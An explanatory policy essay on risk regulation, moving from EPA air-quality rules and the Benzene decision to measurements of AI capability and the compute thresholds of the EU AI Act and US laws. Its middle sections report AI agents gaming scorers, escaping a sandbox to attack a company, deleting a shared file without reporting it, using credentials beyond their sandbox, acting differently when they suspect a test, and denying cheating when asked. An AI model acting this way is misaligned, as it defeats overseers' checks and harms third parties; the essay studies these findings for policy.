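In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Republican attorneys general from 24 states and a group of industry organisations sued, according to Utility Dive. In November 2025, under President Trump, the EPA changed sides and asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the rule. Mitchell Williams' *Clean Air Act US Court of Appeals Addresses EPA Motion for Vacatur* quotes the agency as saying that it "confesses error" because it had skipped the thorough review that Congress requires. The agency also argued that the 2024 rule had unreasonably ignored cost.

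The court refused on 26 June 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Kentucky v. EPA*. The decision was unanimous, and Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* notes that it stopped the agency from bypassing the ordinary process for repealing a rule. Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* that in July another court gave the EPA until 6 February 2027 to decide which areas meet the limit.

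The EPA has more freedom with rules where cost is a factor, such as emission limits for new power plants. For years it put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that such rules prevent. It stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone in January 2026, when it published its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) alongside weaker limits for gas turbines. The agency will take the same approach in every proposal from its air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

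The agency says that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision" and that the effects have become more uncertain as emissions have fallen. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes this explanation and disputes it. The explanation has some merit, because cleaner air puts people lower on the dose-response curve, where the evidence is usually thinner, and a single dollar figure does not show that.

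The Republic reports that the EPA objected to the old estimates partly because they lacked ranges, and the obvious remedy is to publish ranges. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and prevents between 5 and 30 deaths. At the $9 million per life that the nuclear regulator uses, the benefit is between $45 million and $270 million, so it could be smaller or larger than the cost. If the analysis leaves the prevented deaths out of the dollar total, the rule looks like a loss of $100 million even if it prevents 30 deaths. The EPA says it will still count the tonnes of pollution and will return to dollar values once it trusts the modelling. Until then, it will state the costs in dollars but not these benefits.

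Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion in losses from dirtier air, in addition to the harm to the climate.

### Proving a risk before anyone is hurt

Under the Benzene decision, a regulator has to show that a risk is significant before acting on it. OSHA had a study of workers with higher benzene exposures, which had found seven more leukaemia deaths than expected among about 600 people. Using a straight line to estimate the risk at lower exposures requires a data point like that at the high end, and the argument in court is then about how far down to extend the line. If a hazard has not yet caused the harm that people fear, no such data point exists.

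An agency regulating AI under a statute like OSHA's would have to show that AI more likely than not poses a significant risk. That is easier than showing that AI will more likely than not cause harm, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of death can be significant. But the agency would still need a defensible way to tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, which is difficult for catastrophic risk from AI.

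Stevens insisted that OSHA need not wait for deaths before regulating. It could rely on the best available evidence and on cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. The Delaney Clause went further, because a tumour in a laboratory animal was enough to justify a ban. Tests of an AI model's capabilities might serve a similar purpose, although they don't measure injury.

Congress can also shift the burden of proof. Stevens noted that some laws on toxic substances require the party opposing a rule to prove that the substance is safe, but that Congress had not done this for OSHA. He also accepted that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit, to check whether the limit was too high. For a new hazard, a duty to measure and report could begin well before an agency has enough evidence to justify a limit, and would help produce that evidence.

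## Does danger from AI rise smoothly? What the measurements show

Whether danger from AI rises smoothly depends on which of four quantities "danger" refers to. Training compute is an amount the developer chooses. General capability is how well a model does across many kinds of tasks, and dangerous capability is how well it does something harmful, such as breaking into a company's network. Expected harm depends on the other three, on users and safeguards, and on how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful.

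AI capability and harm can rise in different patterns. General capability has climbed fairly steadily for years. On some dangerous tasks, models have gone from always failing to always succeeding within a few releases, while the harm that officials can observe has so far lagged behind.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, regulators could learn little about the next model by testing today's.

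Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets no credit unless every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for near misses. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, most of the suddenness disappeared.

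Their reply helps forecasters, who can look for gradual improvement even while a model's score is still zero. It is less reassuring about danger, because success in the real world is often all or nothing too, as it is for a burglar who gets no money if he opens only nine of the ten locks between him and the safe.

### The length of task an agent can finish

The best-known continuous measure comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for each model relating task length to the chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimates similar time horizons for cyber tasks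 at 80% reliability.

| Estimate | Time for task length to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, all models since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |
| AISI cyber tasks, estimated November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI cyber tasks, estimated February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

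The first two figures come from METR (2026). The third comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The AISI figures come from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the last column is calculated by simple compounding.

METR found that steady doubling fits its data much better than a straight line. The curve is smooth but accelerating, and the acceleration has picked up. At the start of 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra expected the best time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would pass about 40 hours. By March she had concluded that her forecasts were much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

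The individual points are also much less certain than the line drawn through them. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at the latest rate. An interval that wide could hide a fairly large jump. METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't give reliable readings above 16 hours, and has since added longer ones. The full title of its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

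Cheating also inflates scores. On the longest tasks in METR's earlier set, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on cybersecurity puzzles and found that they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores fivefold, so a model that cheats more can look more capable.

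An average over many tasks can also rise smoothly while single tasks flip from impossible to easy. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The average is therefore only a rough guide to when a model will manage a particular task that worries a regulator, such as taking over a power company's network.

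### Biology on paper and at the bench

The most direct way to measure dangerous capability is to test whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind. The researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

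Only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core tasks, or about four people and five people. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely.

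AI helped far more with work done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on weapons-relevant biology problems as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). AI probably helped less in the laboratory because work there also takes steady hands and practice, which a chatbot can't supply.

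Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and each provides only one point on a dose-response curve, where the dose is the model's strength. To learn the curve's shape, researchers would have to repeat the laboratory trial with each new generation of models. A trial that takes a summer to run will usually report on models that developers have already replaced.

### The cyber record before and after Mythos Preview

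Cyber tests are faster and cheaper, so there are many more results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

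Whether this was a jump depends on the measure. AISI's time horizons put Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 well above the trend, but AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. The test had few tasks left that were hard enough to challenge Mythos Preview, which completed all six of the longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, on every attempt. The results therefore show that it was above the trend, but not by how much.

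AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Taking over one of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps. In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, a solid but ordinary improvement on the 16 completed by the next best model, Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the takeover, which it did in three of ten attempts. A later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten, and in three of ten on a second range that no model had finished before. A rule that required only one test of each model, at launch, would have missed the later version's improvement.

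AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which had no deliberate way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as a network whose security design had been reviewed. The results appear in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
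|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 and GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That four-point gain accompanied a change from total failure to total success on the range. AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

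The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network, that the developer's cyber safeguards were off, and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. A defended network might have lowered GPT-6 Astra's success rate to a middling level, which would make the curve look less abrupt.

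The danger also kept rising after the success rate reached 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job as GPT-6 Astra for about 40% of the cost, so an attacker with a fixed budget could try two and a half times as many networks. A trigger based on whether a model can complete the range would treat the two models as equally dangerous.

### Why steady skill can produce sudden danger

A simple calculation explains much of this pattern. If an attack has ten steps that must all work, and a model is equally reliable at each, its chance of finishing is its reliability at a single step raised to the tenth power. The table also shows the chance for an attack with 32 steps, the number in "The Last Ones".

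| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% looks like modest progress on a test of single skills, but it makes the ten-step attack more than five times as likely to succeed and the 32-step attack over 200 times as likely. With longer attacks, the chance of success starts to climb at a higher per-step rate and then rises more steeply. The same arithmetic produced the emergent abilities, but here the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters.

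The calculation assumes that one failure ends the attack. If a model can detect a failed step and retry it once, its reliability per step rises from 80% to 96%, and its chance of finishing ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. Retrying is easy in hacking, at least until a defender notices, but a failed culture in a laboratory can set the work back a week. The same improvement in skill may therefore produce danger sooner in hacking than in laboratory work.

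Danger also starts earlier when there are many attackers. If each attempt has an 11% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have about a 90% chance of at least one success. When one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, a model that usually fails is already dangerous, and a threshold set at "can reliably do this" comes too late.

How sudden the climb seems also depends on how fast skill improves. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 250 points below an opponent can expect about 19% of the points, and one rated 250 above can expect 81%. A program that gained 50 rating points a year would take ten years to move from 19% to 81%, giving people plenty of time to notice. At 50 points a month, it would take ten months.

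### Feedback from AI that improves AI

If AI systems do part of the research that makes better AI systems, each improvement helps produce the next. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI, compares this with a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one new neutron on average, and keeps growing if each releases slightly more. Adding a little uranium raises that average smoothly, but the outcome changes completely once the average passes one.

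The same arithmetic can be applied to AI research. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to another half as large, and so on. The total is then twice the original improvement. If each improvement is 90% as large as the last, the total is ten times the original, and at 99% it is a hundred times. Above 100%, the total has no limit until something else runs short, such as computer chips. The 100% point would be a real threshold, and developers might see little sign of it until they were close.

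Nobody has measured this ratio well. Feedback would shorten METR's doubling times, as observed, but so would heavier spending on chips and researchers. The website also argues that a modest increase in scale can open a huge gap in ability, because human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and otherwise similar. This analogy is weaker, since the website acknowledges that AI models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and that AI had some grasp of language and science from the outset, so language and science may not act as thresholds for AI.

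### The case for gradual change

The record so far supports people who expect gradual change. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but even much larger training runs had brought no very large jumps (ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). Progress has sped up since, although METR's trend line still shows no sudden break.

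They can also say that tests exaggerate what models do in practice. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a checkable answer, and models do worse when the work is messier. AI research also needs experiments that take time and computers, which would slow any feedback. The laboratory trial showed a similar gap between knowledge and practice in biology.

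This argument is weakest for cyber attacks, because a model gets instant, clear feedback about whether it has broken in. But even there, gradualists can point out that the average number of steps completed on "The Last Ones" was rising before any model finished it, so a regulator who tracked partial progress would have had some warning. Nearly everyone thinks the underlying skill grows steadily. The two sides disagree more about how long the steep part of the rise lasts and whether anyone will be measuring the right thing when it begins.

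### Harm has followed a different curve

Successful attacks did not soar in the spring of 2026, although they should have if harm tracked cyber capability directly. Part of the reason is that defenders got the same tools. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month that autumn. In early November, British officials said experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

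Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and did not use new weaknesses or the best models. The rise therefore seems to be due more to price and availability than to what the most capable models can do. After the Zero Energy results, the agency published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

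Because of this delay between capability and harm, regulators who wait for harm will act months late. But if they act on capability alone, they will restrict some models that would have helped defenders more than attackers.

### Misbehaviour does not rise with ability

Some danger comes from what a model does without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts the episode and gives new figures on how often agents cheat.

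Those figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its researchers gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated, such as by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary they should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

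| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's capability index, are among the models that cheat least. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but not wide enough to account for a gap between 1% and 63%. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

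Anthropic found a similarly large change between two versions of one model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. In July, AISI had found a smaller difference between models when it checked five of them for cheating on cyber tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates from 14.1% for GPT-5.4 down to 7.8% for Mythos Preview, the strongest hacker AISI had reported on that spring. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable it is.

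These results don't show that ability makes models safer, because the newest models have also had the newest safety training, and two developers account for most of the low rates. A model that is fairly safe alone can also be much less safe in a team. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others.

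An agent that cheats rarely can also do more total harm than one that cheats often, if it handles many more tasks. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of ten million tasks cheats 80,000 times, while one that cheats in 62.8% of 100,000 tasks cheats 62,800 times. If the first agent is also better at hacking, each instance could do more damage. Capability determines how bad an incident could be, while training, safeguards and use largely determine how often incidents happen.

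### Models that suspect a test

Misbehaviour is hard to measure because a model may act differently if it suspects a test, whereas a radiation badge records the same dose whether or not the worker expects an inspection. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

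The effect on a measured rate could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 40% when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, the measured rate will be about 3.5%. If it is suspicious in only 10% of its real work, it will misbehave in about 36% of that work. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. But a test result of 3.5% would not distinguish this model from one that misbehaves in 3.5% of all its work.

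In AISI's July tests, most of the models that cheated did not admit it when asked (Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), and reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case. Records of what agents do in ordinary use would be better evidence, because a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested, but developers hold most of those records.

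## Training compute as the trigger in European and American law

Most laws on frontier AI use thresholds based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. This is partly because the developer knows that amount, at least roughly, before training starts, and partly because the model cannot change it, whereas a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. The European Union set its main threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Most American rules use 10²⁶, ten times as much.

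### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore:

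training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 10²⁵.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow this formula for many large language models. Developers may instead calculate compute from their hardware use, multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed they used. One of the Commission's examples uses a common type of AI chip that can do 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half speed on average. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days, and 100,000 chips would reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ in the same time. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the computing would cost about $11 million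 for the European threshold and about $110 million for the American one.

The count depends on both a model's size and the amount of training data, so a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. In the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² operations, while training one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³ because it used eleven times as many tokens.

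Deciding which compute to count is harder than doing the multiplication. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly available. It doesn't have to count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or training a separate model whose outputs were used to train this one.

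The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer whose true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵ could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith, which is below the threshold. This matters little if the threshold is only a rough guide to danger, because a 30% difference in compute barely changes what a model can do.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, acknowledges that most risks vary continuously although thresholds are discrete. It compares possible thresholds by when a regulator can know the relevant number, how easy that number is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

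Training compute can trigger rules early because a developer has to budget for it before training. The developer can test capabilities only once a model exists, and count users only after release. This timing matters because a developer can't secure a training run against theft after the run has finished. Methods for counting compute are also fairly well established, and the companies that own the data centres could in principle confirm a developer's figure.

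A compute threshold also exempts most companies from the rules it triggers. Few can afford to spend $100 million on a training run, so a regulator with a small staff can concentrate on those few.

The third advantage is weaker in practice, because developers make the estimate themselves. Bommasani and colleagues warn about an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether it covered them, with the result that few complied. Compute is easier to check than most alternatives, but developers' estimates still need to be checked.

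### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act also has a lower, less well-known compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Commission makes exceptions for narrow models, so a system that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

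The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. A separate Code of Practice explains in detail how to do this. The Act is therefore graded, with the second threshold a hundred times higher than the first.

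A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that its model will cross it, which can happen before training begins. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider argue, with the notice, that its model is an exception. The provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

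The provider can't win this argument by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks. In its view, the safeguards only help the provider meet its duties. In the terms of British safety law, the threshold classifies models by hazard, and the duties address the risk.

The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Commission guidance lists test results, the number of users and access to tools among the criteria. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. Under *Article 51*, the Commission can also change the threshold without a new law from Parliament.

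The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The American thresholds

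President Biden set the first American compute threshold in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York then passed their own laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose triggers combine training compute with a company's revenue.

| Rule | Status | Threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government |
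| SB 53, first step | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| SB 53, second step | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ and annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
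| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill of September 2025 | 10²⁶ | Take part in a federal testing programme before release |
| Anthropic's proposal | Published in June 2026 | 10²⁵, plus AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Test models, publish the results, hire independent evaluators and keep models secure |

The executive order was unusual in setting a lower threshold for models trained on genetic sequences. Such a model can be useful to a biologist, and so to someone making a weapon, with a thousandth of the compute set as the general threshold. A single threshold for all models would either miss these specialised models or catch many harmless general ones.

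California's two steps place fewer duties on a start-up with a very large model than on a rich company with the same model. This reduces the burden on firms with few staff, although the start-up's model is no less dangerous. Neither step forbids anything, so a company that crosses one by accident mainly has to write and publish more.

The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can change its threshold on its own but has not yet done so.

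Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give the government the stronger power to block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The company argues that publishing safety practices, as the state laws require, is no longer enough. The proposal combines the European compute threshold, which is lower than California's, with a financial test, so it would not necessarily cover many more companies than California's law does.

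### Five developers under three rules

The companies in this table are invented, and all their revenue comes from AI. The compute column gives the training compute of each company's largest model.

| Developer | Compute | Revenue | Research spending | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $15 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Both steps | Covered |
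| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | $1.5 billion | Systemic-risk duties | First step | Covered |
| Small lab | 2 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $200 million | Systemic-risk duties | Exempt | Exempt |
| Maker of small, efficient models | 3 × 10²⁴ | $2 billion | $400 million | Basic duties | Exempt | Exempt |
| Company that builds agents on other firms' models | None | $3 billion | $500 million | No duties as a model provider | Exempt | Exempt |

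All three rules cover the two developers with the largest models, but only some cover the small lab. The maker of small models and the agent company escape most of the duties, even though either might sell the most capable hacking system of the five. The first might have trained its models on a larger model's answers, and the second might have found a better way to use someone else's model.

### The same compute buys more ability each year

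Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months, after roughly 3.3 halvings.

The table applies the estimate and both ends of the interval to a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act.

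| Halving time | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ | Compute for the same ability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 7 × 10²² |
| 8 months | 27 months | 4 × 10²³ |
| 14 months | 47 months | 2 × 10²⁴ |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could now match that model with a fifth or less of the compute, well below the systemic-risk threshold. At the fastest rate, the compute needed would be below even the lower threshold for general-purpose models. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the rate for hacking or biology could be different.

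More models are crossing the threshold because developers have more money and better chips. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate most of these figures. Fewer models have passed 10²⁶, but anyone with 100,000 of the chips in the Commission's example could train about 15 such models a year.

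A fixed threshold therefore becomes too strict over time, because it covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier, and too lenient, because increasingly capable models fall below it.

### Whether to raise the threshold or lower it

Most of the political pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, and the official text of July 2026 kept the threshold at 10²⁵.

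Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission does not take this to mean a fixed level of ability. On that reading, the threshold should rise as the best models improve. Lawmakers could set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The number of models above it would then stay more manageable, and regulators could concentrate on new abilities.

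If the purpose is instead to catch any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall. Advances in newer models don't make a pathogen less deadly. Raising the threshold would release developers from their duties for models at least as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers in 2023.

The best argument for raising the threshold anyway is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If ten other models offer the same help, strict duties for an eleventh achieve little, and defenders may have adapted in the meantime. This argument is more convincing for hacking than for biology, because software companies can patch the weaknesses that older models find, but there is no equivalent fix for the human body. Even in hacking, models behind the frontier can still do considerable harm, as the British attacks of late 2026 showed, so if the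 threshold rises with the frontier, some other rule must cover the models below it.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger parent model. The European count includes the compute used to generate those outputs, if the outputs aren't public, but not the compute used to train the parent.

Suppose a parent model with a trillion parameters took 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold. It generates a trillion tokens of training material, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The student model has 30 billion parameters and trains on five trillion tokens, including the parent's, which takes another 9 × 10²³. The student's official total is 2.9 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the threshold, although some of its ability came from a model far above it. If the parent's outputs were public, the total would be 9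 × 10²³.

Leaving out the parent model's training compute is understandable, because one parent can be used to train hundreds of students, and counting its full compute for each would put even tiny models above the threshold. But a student may have learned the same skills that made the parent dangerous. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

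### Ability added after training

A model can also do better with more computation when it answers, for example by reasoning for longer or by trying many solutions and picking the best. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this improvement an inference gain, because running a finished model is called inference. They cite a technique that made a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba, with 4 billion parameters, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at a high setting. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, so by the standard formula, training the small model took about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

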